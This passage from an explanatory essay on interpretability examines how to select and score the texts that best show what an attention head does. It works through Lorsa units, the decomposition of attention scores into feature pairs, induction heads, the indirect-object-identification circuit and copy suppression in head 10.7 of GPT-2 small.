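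Other units are informative only in combination. When Llama reads "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One responds most strongly to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. The top texts for any one of these units would suggest a vague preference for certain numbers, and a reader could easily miss that together they identify the number exactly.

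He and colleagues also counted how many of the original heads it took to account for 90% of each unit in Pythia-160M. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. (These figures are from their appendix; in the main text they put the share of units spread over several heads at about 25%.) So for many units, no single head's top texts would show the same behaviour.

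To compare the units with autoencoder features, they had GPT-4o write explanations from top examples and use them to predict activations on other texts. Across 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. Half of the test texts were random, so this test also does little to catch explanations that are too broad. On this evidence, Lorsa's advantage seems to come more from giving each unit an attention pattern to inspect than from making units easier to explain. By 2026, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* let visitors trace Lorsa units through Qwen3-1.7B alongside features for the MLP layers.

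### Explaining why a head attended to a token

An attention pattern shows which token a head attended to, but not why. Autoencoders trained on attention outputs don't explain this either, because those outputs are computed after the attention weights have been set. Many studies of how features interact hold the attention weights fixed, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does. But when a model answers a multiple-choice question, choosing which option to attend to may be the whole computation.

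Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the attention score itself, meaning the match score before the softmax. This score is a product of the running states at the query and key tokens. If autoencoders express both states as sums of features, multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of features:

f_q · f_k · (d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k)

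Here f_q and f_k are the activations of a query feature and a key feature, and d_q and d_k are their directions. Further terms cover constants and the autoencoders' reconstruction error. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the part in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score, which multiplies the key token's attention weight relative to any other token's by about 20.

Kamath and colleagues applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. The source of the difference was clear from the heads that carried the features on "banana", but not from the features themselves. In one group of heads, pairing yellow with banana raises the attention score and pairing red with banana lowers it. In another group, the effects are reversed. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature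 and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed to no. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

The largest attention weights for one of these heads might come from texts about a banana, a sum and a dozen other things with nothing obvious in common. The feature pairs could show that each text contains a match. Kamath and colleagues explain one prompt at a time, but a researcher could apply the same terms to a dataset, sorting token pairs by the contribution of a single feature pair and reading the top ones.

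The method explains one token's score, but the softmax makes all tokens compete for attention, so a complete explanation must also cover why the others received less. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects. This is a serious gap, because Friedman and colleagues' distractors are one such effect. It may also take many feature pairs to account for a score. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of one query direction and one key direction, and couldn't match the originals well with a reasonable number of pairs. He and colleagues ran into a similar limit with Lorsa, whose performance dropped sharply when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. Groups of Lorsa units therefore share full-sized queries and keys, so a unit's attention pattern can be as complicated as an ordinary head's, even though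 its output is simple.

### Missing behaviours, unused features and split copying

Ranking by feature leaves out whatever the features fail to capture. In GPT-2 small, the autoencoders failed to recover between 1% and 24% of the recoverable loss, depending on the layer. Lorsa left about 11% of the variance unexplained in one test on Pythia-160M. Switching methods may not help much, because He and colleagues found that the errors of Lorsa and of autoencoders tend to be large on the same tokens and to point in similar directions. A behaviour that appears only in the error would have no list of top texts. But the error is itself a vector, so one can rank tokens by its norm and read the texts where the features fail most. Ranking by the norm of the head's full output is still useful as a check because it includes what the features miss.

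Training takes additional compute. Friedman and colleagues trained on 2 billion tokens, and Lorsa has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces. Much of this compute can be wasted on dead features, which never activate. Neuronpedia's page for feature 2804 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small shows no known activations in a sample of 36,864 prompts, and the feature's head shares are nearly even, from 0.06 to 0.10. The page still gives an automatic explanation, "instances of the word 't'", but this can't be evidence about any head because the feature has no top texts.

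In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found a likely cause of dead features. Attention outputs effectively use only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs, so features that start in random directions often point in directions the outputs barely use. Starting them in directions the outputs do use, together with a different training algorithm, cut dead features from 87% to below 1% in a million-feature autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B. Anyone using a published autoencoder can skip the training. Ranking texts for every feature in every layer then takes one forward pass per text, far fewer than ablating each head.

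The time needed to read the results is harder to reduce. Friedman and colleagues' autoencoders have 294,912 features in total, so 20 texts for each would make almost 6 million. Few people will read more than a small selection, such as the ten features per head in Kissane and colleagues' survey.

Splitting also hides general behaviours. Autoencoders find hundreds of separate features for copying what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, each for a different word. The top texts for the "board" feature show that the model can complete "black" with "board" when "blackboard" has appeared before, but not that the same heads would do this for almost any word.

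One can regroup such features by the heads that carry them. Jermyn and colleagues found that copying features often had nearly identical mixtures of heads, and that grouping features by these mixtures also brought together other features with related meanings. Group sizes varied smoothly, with no obvious point to stop dividing, so the researcher has to decide how broad a behaviour should be. After choosing a group, one can add up its features' contributions to the head's output and rank tokens by the norm of the sum. For a head that does little except copy, this would give nearly the same list as ranking by the norm of the head's whole output, which requires no training.

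## Testing the rules on induction heads

Nanda proposes testing the scoring rules on heads that researchers already understand, starting with induction heads. Induction heads suit this test because a program can find where they should respond in ordinary text, so nobody has to judge thousands of texts by eye.

### How researchers identify induction heads

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, later, another "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", an induction head attends to "D", the first token of "Dursley", and raises the score of "D" as the next token. In general, after A B … A, the head attends to B and predicts B. It usually relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "D" then contains the information that "Mrs" came before it, and the induction head's query at the second "Mrs" matches that information.

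Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next. In copying, it raises the logit of the token it attends to. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Dursley" just because it plausibly follows "Mrs", whether or not the pair had occurred before. Random tokens rule this out, which is one reason *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also uses them.

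Olsson and colleagues computed the prefix-matching score by repeating a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measuring the average share of attention that a head gave to the token predicted by induction. For the copying score, they used 25 random tokens without repetition. They converted the head's output into changes in the logits, computed the share of the total increase that went to the attended token, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1.

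A head can do well on one score and badly on the other. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that also matches words across English, French and German scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process this head's output further.

They also zeroed heads one at a time in their small models, holding all attention patterns fixed, and measured the effect on how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of this improvement seemed to come from induction heads. They didn't ablate heads in their larger models, where the evidence that induction heads matter is mostly correlational.

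### Labelling ordinary text

The test of a scoring rule has four steps:

1. Choose several heads that independent evidence identifies as induction heads, and some other heads as controls.
2. Label every token in a sample of ordinary text where the pattern applies, meaning that the same token has occurred earlier in the text.
3. For each head, rank the tokens by each scoring rule, keeping at most one token per text.
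4. Compare the share of labelled tokens in the top k with their share in all the text.

The enrichment is the first share divided by the second. Suppose 90 of a head's top 100 tokens carry the label, compared with 10% of all tokens. The enrichment is ninefold. These numbers, and those in the tables below, are invented. A random 100 tokens would include about 10 labelled ones, give or take 3, so chance can't explain the result.

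The maximum enrichment depends on how common the label is. A perfect rule has an enrichment of 10 when 10% of tokens are labelled, but only 2.5 when 40% are, so rules can be compared only on the same text with the same label. Tokens late in a text also have more earlier tokens to repeat, so a rule that favours late tokens would show some enrichment for any head. A fair baseline therefore uses tokens at the same positions as the top 100. If 20% of those tokens carry the label, the enrichment is 4.5 instead of 9.

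One could also require that the text continues with B. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Potter" appears after two cases of "Mrs Dursley". Olsson and colleagues found that their model got worse at predicting "Potter" there during the stage of training when induction heads formed, because it had started to predict "Dursley". This requirement would exclude that "Mrs", even though the head works as usual there.

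Requiring B to follow would give direct effect an unfair advantage, because direct effect measures the score of the token that actually follows. Attention weights and output norms can't depend directly on whether B follows, since a GPT-type model has no access to the next token. The looser label doesn't put direct effect at a disadvantage, because it also covers every place where B does follow. However, it covers nearly every comma and "the" in a long text, so leaving out the most common tokens would help.

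The controls should include random heads from the same layers as the induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used such controls in its ablations to rule out differences between layers as an explanation. If a rule also ranked many labelled tokens at the top for random heads, it would be picking out repetitive text in general, and the 90 out of 100 would be much weaker evidence for the rule.

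Another useful control is a duplicate-token head, which attends from the second A to the first A instead of to B. Kissane and colleagues list head 3.0 of GPT-2 small (head 0 in layer 3) as one. You can distinguish it from an induction head by checking which key token contributes most to the output, but not by the label alone, because its top tokens should nearly all be repeats.

| Head | Labelled tokens in the top 100 | Labelled tokens where B contributes most |
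|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 90 | 84 |
| Duplicate-token head | 88 | 2 |
| Random head from the same layer | 14 | 1 |

### Test heads chosen by their attention

The prefix-matching score is an average of attention weights. A head qualifies as an induction head by giving B a large weight whenever A recurs, and a rule based on the largest weight ranks those tokens highly. Choosing test heads by prefix matching therefore favours attention-based rules. The test is only partly circular, because the selection uses random tokens and the ranking uses ordinary text, where the head may attend strongly for other reasons. But a head that attends to B and writes almost nothing would still be selected, and output norm would then look like a bad rule even though it correctly ranked those tokens low.

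Prefix matching can also occur without copying. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with good prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that prefix matching weakened but didn't disappear when training no longer explicitly optimised for copying from the context. In another experiment, researchers inserted the output of a partly trained layer containing previous-token heads into a randomly initialised model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Both scores are low, but the later heads were untrained, so the increase can't reflect a learned ability to copy. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* accordingly calls heads chosen by this score "behavioural" induction heads and treats the score as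 a proxy.

Evidence of copying reduces the bias, especially if it comes from the weights alone. A head's weights determine a matrix that gives the effect of attending to any token on the logits of every token. Positive eigenvalues of this matrix indicate that tokens tend to raise their own logits. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values gives a score of 1 for an ideal copying head. In small models without MLP layers, this score correlated well with the text-based copying score.

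Both copying scores are ratios, however, so a head that copies weakly can score as high as one that copies strongly. The scores exclude heads that write the wrong thing, and ablation can exclude heads that write too little. If zeroing a head makes the model worse at predicting the second copy of a random sequence, the head must write enough to affect that prediction.

One could therefore choose test heads without measuring attention, by requiring that ablating the head raises loss on the second copy and that its eigenvalue score, which tests for copying, is clearly positive. Ablation alone would also select the previous-token heads that induction depends on. Most of these should fail the copying test, because they write information in a form that later heads use. This selection has the opposite bias, since it favours rules based on effects, and it would miss induction heads whose role other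 heads take over after ablation. I would run the test on both sets of heads and distrust any rule that does well on only one.

### Matches that a literal label misses

Genuine induction heads also attend in ways that their label doesn't describe. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a test of this in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' work. His group replaced an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a simple rule, attending only to the first token and to exact one-token matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference that ablating the head would cause. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. Even in a model this small, the expanded rule didn't account for about a quarter of the head's benefit.

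In larger models, the match can be abstract. The rhyme head that Luger and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The text contains no earlier "gleam", so this can't be literal induction. They traced the attention to a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then promotes a line break as the next token, copying what it attended to as a literal induction head would.

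A literal label would count "gleam" as an error, although it had the highest attention weight in its text, above some ordinary repeats. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". Early induction heads in their model often copy literally, while middle-layer heads tend to match more loosely. A low labelled share for a middle-layer head could therefore mean the label is too narrow, even if the scoring rule works well.

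Kissane and colleagues studied a "board" feature in a two-layer model, where a single induction head accounts for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. The feature is active when a token that was earlier followed by "board" appears again. They compared the feature with a program that looked for this pattern. Its strongest activations closely matched the program's label, but some moderate ones were cases of inexact "board" induction that the program had missed.

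They also found 68 tokens in a million where the program matched the pattern but the feature was inactive. They read all of them and concluded that "board" was clearly not the right prediction, often because the context more strongly suggested another token. Missed matches lower the labelled share of the top list, and unsuitable matches raise the labelled share of the whole text. Both errors make the enrichment look smaller than it is.

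The literal label still describes much of what this head does. Kissane and colleagues selected 586 features that belonged mainly to the same head. For each feature, they took the token it promoted most and checked whether the feature was active in at least 60% of the places where literal induction would predict that token. Of the 586, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features that had little to do with the head.

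Match length matters as well. In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues compared heads 5.1 and 5.5 on random tokens. Head 5.1 gave the predicted token less than 0.3 of its attention after a one-token match, but more than 0.7 after longer ones. Head 5.5 gave it about 0.7 after a one-token match. They then took longer matches from real text and changed one token so that only a one-token match remained. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave it 0.43.

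A one-token label wouldn't count head 5.1's top tokens as errors, because every two-token match is also a one-token match. But it would hide the difference between the heads, since both might score 90 out of 100. Recording the length of the longest match at each token would show that difference.

Longer context can also determine which earlier occurrence a head uses. If "Mrs" has preceded both "Dursley" and "Potter", a literal label allows either as B. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "context matching" heads that help with such choices. Zeroing one of them substantially reduced a later induction head's attention to the right successor. Zeroing groups of them worsened the model's predictions much more than zeroing random groups of the same size. When the test checks key tokens, it should therefore record which successor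 fits the wider context.

The simplest fix for an incomplete label is to read the unlabelled tokens in the top list. They should be mixed with random tokens, and the reader shouldn't know which are which, because a person looking for inexact matches can find some resemblance between almost any two words. If 7 of the 10 unlabelled tokens in the invented example turned out to be real matches, the rule would have found 97 good examples, not 90.

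### What each of Nanda's rules should do

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Nanda's five candidates on induction heads. The closest precedent is another experiment by Kissane and colleagues. In a random sample of training text, they kept tokens where heads 5.1 and 5.5 gave more than 0.3 of their attention to something other than the first token. Most of head 5.1's cases were long matches, and most of head 5.5's were one-token matches. This suggests that selecting for strong attention finds induction in ordinary text, but the experiment used only an attention threshold, so it doesn't show whether another rule would work better.

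The rest of this section has to rely on reasoning. In a made-up example, an induction head is at three query tokens, each with four tokens to attend to. The first of the four is a sink whose transformed value vector is zero, and the other three have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. With no match, the attention weights are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. With one match, they are 0.07, 0.91, 0.01 and 0.01. With two matches that have different successors, they are 0.07, 0.46, 0.46 and 0.01.

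| Score | No match | One match | Two matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output norm | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention entropy (nats) | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Largest attention weight outside the first token | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Sum of value-weighted attention | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Largest value-weighted attention | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Entropy after value weighting (nats) | 1.10 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

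Output norm should do well, because an induction head writes almost nothing when it has no match. The norm also ranks clear matches above ambiguous ones. If rare words have longer vectors, as they do in BERT, its top list may be mostly repeated rare names. The sum of value-weighted attention should find matches about equally well, but it doesn't distinguish clear matches from ambiguous ones.

Ranking texts by their largest attention weight outside the first token should also do well, though this rule benefits more than the others from choosing heads by prefix matching. Its main weakness is that it can pick texts with attention sinks after the first token. Ranking by the largest value-weighted attention should avoid most of these sinks.

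Maximum entropy looks better here than one might expect, because attention resting on the first token has low entropy. But if the head gave 0.6 of its attention to the first token and spread the rest evenly over 40 others, the entropy would be 2.15 nats, higher than for either kind of match. The output norm would be only 0.06 if the vectors of those 40 tokens were also at right angles and of length 1. Minimum entropy fails because it ranks the idle token highest.

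After value weighting, minimum entropy gives the right order in the table. But if the idle token's remaining 0.03 of attention all fell on one key token, its entropy would be 0 and it would rank first, so I expect the test to expose the weakness of the entropy rules fairly quickly. The other four rules should all find plenty of literal repeats. To separate them, the test would probably need heads with later sinks, or heads whose matches differ in how much they write.

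## Testing the rules on heads that copy or suppress names and words

The second test Nanda proposed uses heads that do a more complicated job than induction. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The circuit that performs it has 26 heads in seven classes. Some write the answer and others only influence where later heads attend, so no scoring rule should work equally well on all of them.

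### How GPT-2 small finds the missing name

The circuit solves the task roughly as follows: it lists the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | where the first "John" is |
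| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | "went" | where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | which name to avoid |
| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | varies | mostly a name, mainly when the name movers are missing |

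The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. These heads lower John's score indirectly, by changing the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, reports 79.7% accuracy. The gap presumably comes from different prompts or a stricter definition of success.

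### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". They replaced one head's output on the original sentence with its output on the copy, but let the change reach only one chosen destination. All the other heads on the way there kept their original outputs. If the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shrank, the head had been sending useful information to that destination.

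Three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) stood out as helpful and two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) as harmful when the destination was the final running state. The same procedure found the four S-inhibition heads when the destination was the name movers' queries. Tracing what those heads read led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and tracing the induction heads' keys led to the previous-token heads.

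The name movers gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the running state at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the matrices that turn a head's input into its output, and looked at which tokens the result would promote. The name itself was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for every name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

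On average, the S-inhibition heads put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Their output carries two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. The other name's logit originally exceeded that of "John" by an average of 3.55. Replacing the name signal with one for a random name lowered this difference to 2.45, while reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". A position doesn't correspond to any word, so a reader who looked only at the words these heads promote would learn little about their main function.

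This circuit is a good but incomplete answer key. Replacing the outputs of all heads outside it with averages left 87% of the original logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, they found sets that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart. The full model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

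### What each rule should detect

The table shows how each rule should score the example sentence if the text continues with "Mary". These are predictions based on what Wang and colleagues report about the heads, not measurements.

| Class | Largest attention weight | Output norm | Direct effect on the next token | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | High | High | High | Small rise in loss if backups take over |
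| Negative name movers | High | High | Strongly negative | Loss falls |
| S-inhibition heads | High | Probably high | Small | Loss rises |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | High at second "John" for most | Probably high there | Doesn't measure their role | Loss rises at "Mary" |
| Previous-token heads | High almost everywhere | Unclear | Doesn't measure their role | Loss rises at "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | High for some | Unclear | Small | Little change unless the name movers are also missing |

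Across 500 sentences, the attention that name movers gave a name correlated at more than 0.81 with how far their output pointed towards that name. Ranking those sentences by attention and by direct effect should therefore give similar lists. Ablation is less reliable for these heads, because removing all three at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

Measuring direct effect can miss an S-inhibition head entirely, because the head works by changing where the name movers attend. Ablation also measures the effect of that change. When Wang and colleagues removed all four S-inhibition heads from the circuit, the logit difference fell to 0.24. Putting back any one of them raised it to between 0.43 and 1.01, so each makes some difference even without the others.

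Wang and colleagues replaced each output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. This removes the information that a name is repeated but keeps the grammatical information. Someone ranking ordinary text has no matching template for each sentence and would have to use an average over the dataset, which removes both. The texts with the largest rise in loss may then be ones where a head supplied grammatical information unrelated to repeated names.

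At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went", and ordinary induction would raise the score of "went" as the next word. The sentence continues with "gave" instead, so the heads' direct effect there is likely to be small or negative. They matter for the task because they pass on a position that later heads use to avoid "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in outputs from sentences where the position signal had changed. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect.

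Ranking texts by feature could help here, because one head may have separate features for ordinary induction and for repeated names. Kissane and colleagues found groups of features in GPT-2 small for predicting names from the context, detecting duplicate tokens and suppressing copies. The top texts for a single feature could show behaviour that is missing from the top texts for the whole head, where examples of the head's other uses may rank higher.

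### Test heads chosen by their effect

Wang and colleagues selected every head in the circuit by its effect on the logit difference. This favours effect-based rules, much as choosing induction heads by prefix matching favours attention-based rules. A head that writes a long vector on IOI sentences without changing the answer isn't in the circuit, so the test can't show whether output norm describes such heads well.

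The advantage is partial, because the selection compared heads on the same sentences, while a ranking compares texts for one head. The measures also differ. Two of the backup name movers, 10.2 and 11.9, attend equally to both names and write both. If such a head adds 1 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", its effect on the logit difference is 0, but its direct effect on "Mary" is close to 1.

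The name-copying test is a fairer way to choose heads because it uses the head's weights without measuring whether the model's answer changes. A researcher could include every head that scores above, say, 90% on it, whether or not the head matters for IOI. There is no equally simple test for S-inhibition heads, which mostly write information about positions. For these, the researcher could at least add control heads from the same layers that attend strongly to the second "John" but have no measurable effect on the answer.

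### Finding the task and finding the head's behaviour

Induction opportunities occur throughout ordinary text, but IOI sentences are rare because they need two names, a repetition of one of them, and a place where the other comes next. Suppose that a sample of 10 million tokens contains 10 such sentences, and 20,000 other places where a name mover copies a name just as strongly. If their order is random, the top 20 will include an IOI sentence only about 1% of the time. A list without any would still be a good description of a head that copies names.

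Whether a rule recovers the task and whether it describes the head correctly are separate questions, and a rule may do well on one and badly on the other. To test the first, a researcher could add IOI sentences and their three-name counterparts to the dataset and see whether the IOI sentences rank higher. This comparison should be useful for duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads, because only the IOI sentences repeat a name. It is less suitable for name movers, which may write a long vector for some name in both sentences. If output norm then ranks the two together, that ranking describes the head correctly.

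Testing whether a rule recovers a head's general behaviour requires labels for ordinary text, made with the procedure used for induction heads. Those labels shouldn't be copied from the heads' names in the circuit. Wang and colleagues found that most of the regular and backup name movers also raised the score of the correct next token on repeated sequences of random tokens, while the negative name movers lowered it. Those sequences contained no sentences and hardly any names, so a name mover whose top texts are full of repeated serial numbers might be behaving as usual.

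"Subject" may also be too narrow a label for the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" so that both names occurred twice. The S-inhibition heads then attended to both the second "Mary" and the second "John", and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. "Attends to repeated names" seems to describe these heads better for both kinds of sentence.

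One duplicate-token head, 0.10, shows that a task can reveal little of what a head usually does. On OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, it attends strongly to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, the head attends to the earlier occurrence. Ranking by largest attention weight would probably fill its list with tokens attending to themselves. The introduction to HeadVis on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, reports a general finding from earlier work that heads behave differently on broad data than on specific datasets.

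### Head 10.7 on ordinary text

In the IOI circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover. It attends to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers that name's score. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on OpenWebText and found a more general explanation. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

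They chose texts by ablation. At each token, they replaced the head's output with its average and measured how much the loss rose, then sampled from the 5% of tokens with the largest rises. These tokens accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. A sampled token counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- Just before the head, one of the model's ten most likely next tokens had already occurred in the text.
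- That earlier token was among the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

The first condition uses the logit lens, which scores possible next tokens by treating the model's intermediate state as its final one. All three conditions held in 80% of the sample. In one example, "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the model predicts "Adobe" again, but the next word is "passwords". Applying the same conditions to random tokens would show how unusual 80% is. Common words recur so often that the first condition alone must hold in many places.

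Ranking by direct effect on the correct token would have done badly here. Suppose the correct token is "war", the model without head 10.7 gives "love" a probability of 0.6 and "war" 0.3, and the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2. The probability of "war" rises to 0.62 and the loss falls by 0.73 nats, but the head's direct effect on "war" is almost 0. If the correct token had been "love", the same output would have had a direct effect of −2 and raised the loss by 1.27 nats.

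The strongest direct effects therefore come from texts where the suppression was a mistake, including IOI sentences. A reader of that list would see a head that repeatedly suppresses correct answers, which is close to what "negative name mover" suggests. Ranking texts by how much the loss rises after ablation puts the useful cases near the top and the IOI sentences near the bottom. Reading both ends of this list would show that the head does the same thing in each.

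The new description also explains why the head looked negative in several studies. On repeated random tokens, induction heads predict the right next token by copying, so a head that suppresses copies works against the correct prediction. McDougall and colleagues compared heads across several models on this test and on IOI, and 10.7 scored highest on both kinds of suppression. When they removed the name movers from the IOI circuit, 10.7 and 11.10 had less copying to suppress, and their weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation. The head suppressed names in the IOI sentences only because those were the words the model was copying.

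### Checking the explanation beyond the top texts

McDougall and colleagues also looked for copy suppression in the head's weights. They first tested how the head changes the logits when it attends only to one token. For 84.70% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then used each token's output vector as the query, to imitate a model that strongly predicts that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head matched this query best with an earlier copy of the same token.

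To see whether the output behaves this way on real text, they collected pairs of tokens from OpenWebText where the head's attention weight was above 10%. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed, which is almost as often as the weights predicted. The 78.24% isn't comparable with the 80% above, because it measures only what the head writes, not whether the model had been about to copy the token.

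Some apparent exceptions were near matches. In 42% of pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". As with induction, a label that accepts only identical tokens would undercount the head's behaviour.

They then estimated how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains over the whole dataset. They kept the contributions from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From each contribution that remained, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They measured the resulting change in predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If D₁ is the average divergence with this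 reduced head and D₂ the average divergence when its direct effect is ablated completely, then

effect explained = 1 − D₁ / D₂

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens it draws on gave 95.2%.

| Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, all tokens | 76.9% |
| KL divergence, the 1% of tokens where ablation matters most | 88.1% |
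| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss | 45% |

The two loss figures differ so much because errors in opposite directions cancel in the first but add up in the second. Head 10.7 raised the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowered it on. The 45% is the stricter test because it measures how well the explanation accounts for the size of the change at each token. KL divergence also gives little weight to unlikely tokens, which can dominate a ranking by loss.

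The same kind of ablation preserved the most for 10.7, but it also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so part of the 76.9% reflects how mild the ablation is. The explanation of why the head attends to a token is also weaker than that of what it writes. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed its attention using only the running state's component along each earlier token's output vector, they recovered 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting corrections for each token raised this to 61%. Copy suppression is well supported as the head's main role, but something besides the plain prediction of a word also affects how strongly it acts.

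### A hackathon tool on the same head

A hackathon tool called attention-data produced a very different description of head 10.7. Its demonstration ran GPT-2 small on 100 texts from OpenWebText and scored tokens by dividing their attention by the amount an even spread would give. The tool then gave 20 examples to GPT-3.5 and asked it to identify the themes in the head's attention.

The ten highest scores were all 29.0, for tokens including "in", "measure", "children" and "week". The tool gives a token exactly this score when all the attention falls on one of 29 tokens, so the tie looks more like a maximum set by text length than a ranking. Most of the snippets also look like the openings of articles. The author warned that attention to the first token seemed too high and might be a bug, and called the setting that suppressed it a temporary, unprincipled hack.

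GPT-3.5 wrote that the head focuses on proper nouns, on words for actions and events, and on the beginnings and ends of sentences. It didn't mention copying or suppression. It had little chance of finding suppression, because the attention pattern for "love" would look the same whether the head raised or lowered the word's logit. A fuller display would also show the model's prediction before the head and the tokens whose logits the head lowers.

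This example illustrates what can go wrong, but it isn't a controlled comparison with the copy-suppression study. The two differ in the number of texts, the score, the information shown and the reader. The possible bug, if real, also affects the score. McDougall and colleagues used a 10% attention threshold, and their work is evidence that attention can select useful examples of this head. A controlled test would use the same texts and reader, change only the scoring rule, and then repeat the comparison with the suppressed tokens shown.

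Using a newer language model as the reader creates another problem, because it may have memorized the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the IOI circuit by GPT-5. The account names individual heads, but it attributes a paper on the circuit to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues worked. It also describes S-inhibition heads as suppressing the subject's logit at the final position, when their main role is to redirect the name movers' attention. A test should therefore hide the head's number and the name of the model being studied, and check the reader's description against new texts instead of the head's published label.

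## Whether the top-ranked texts represent what a head does

Even with a good scoring rule, the top 20 tokens in a dataset of a million are only 0.002% of the tokens where the head could have acted. Those 20 describe the head well only if it does the same thing, more weakly, on the others. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small nearly meets this condition, since McDougall and colleagues found that it has one main role across the whole training distribution.

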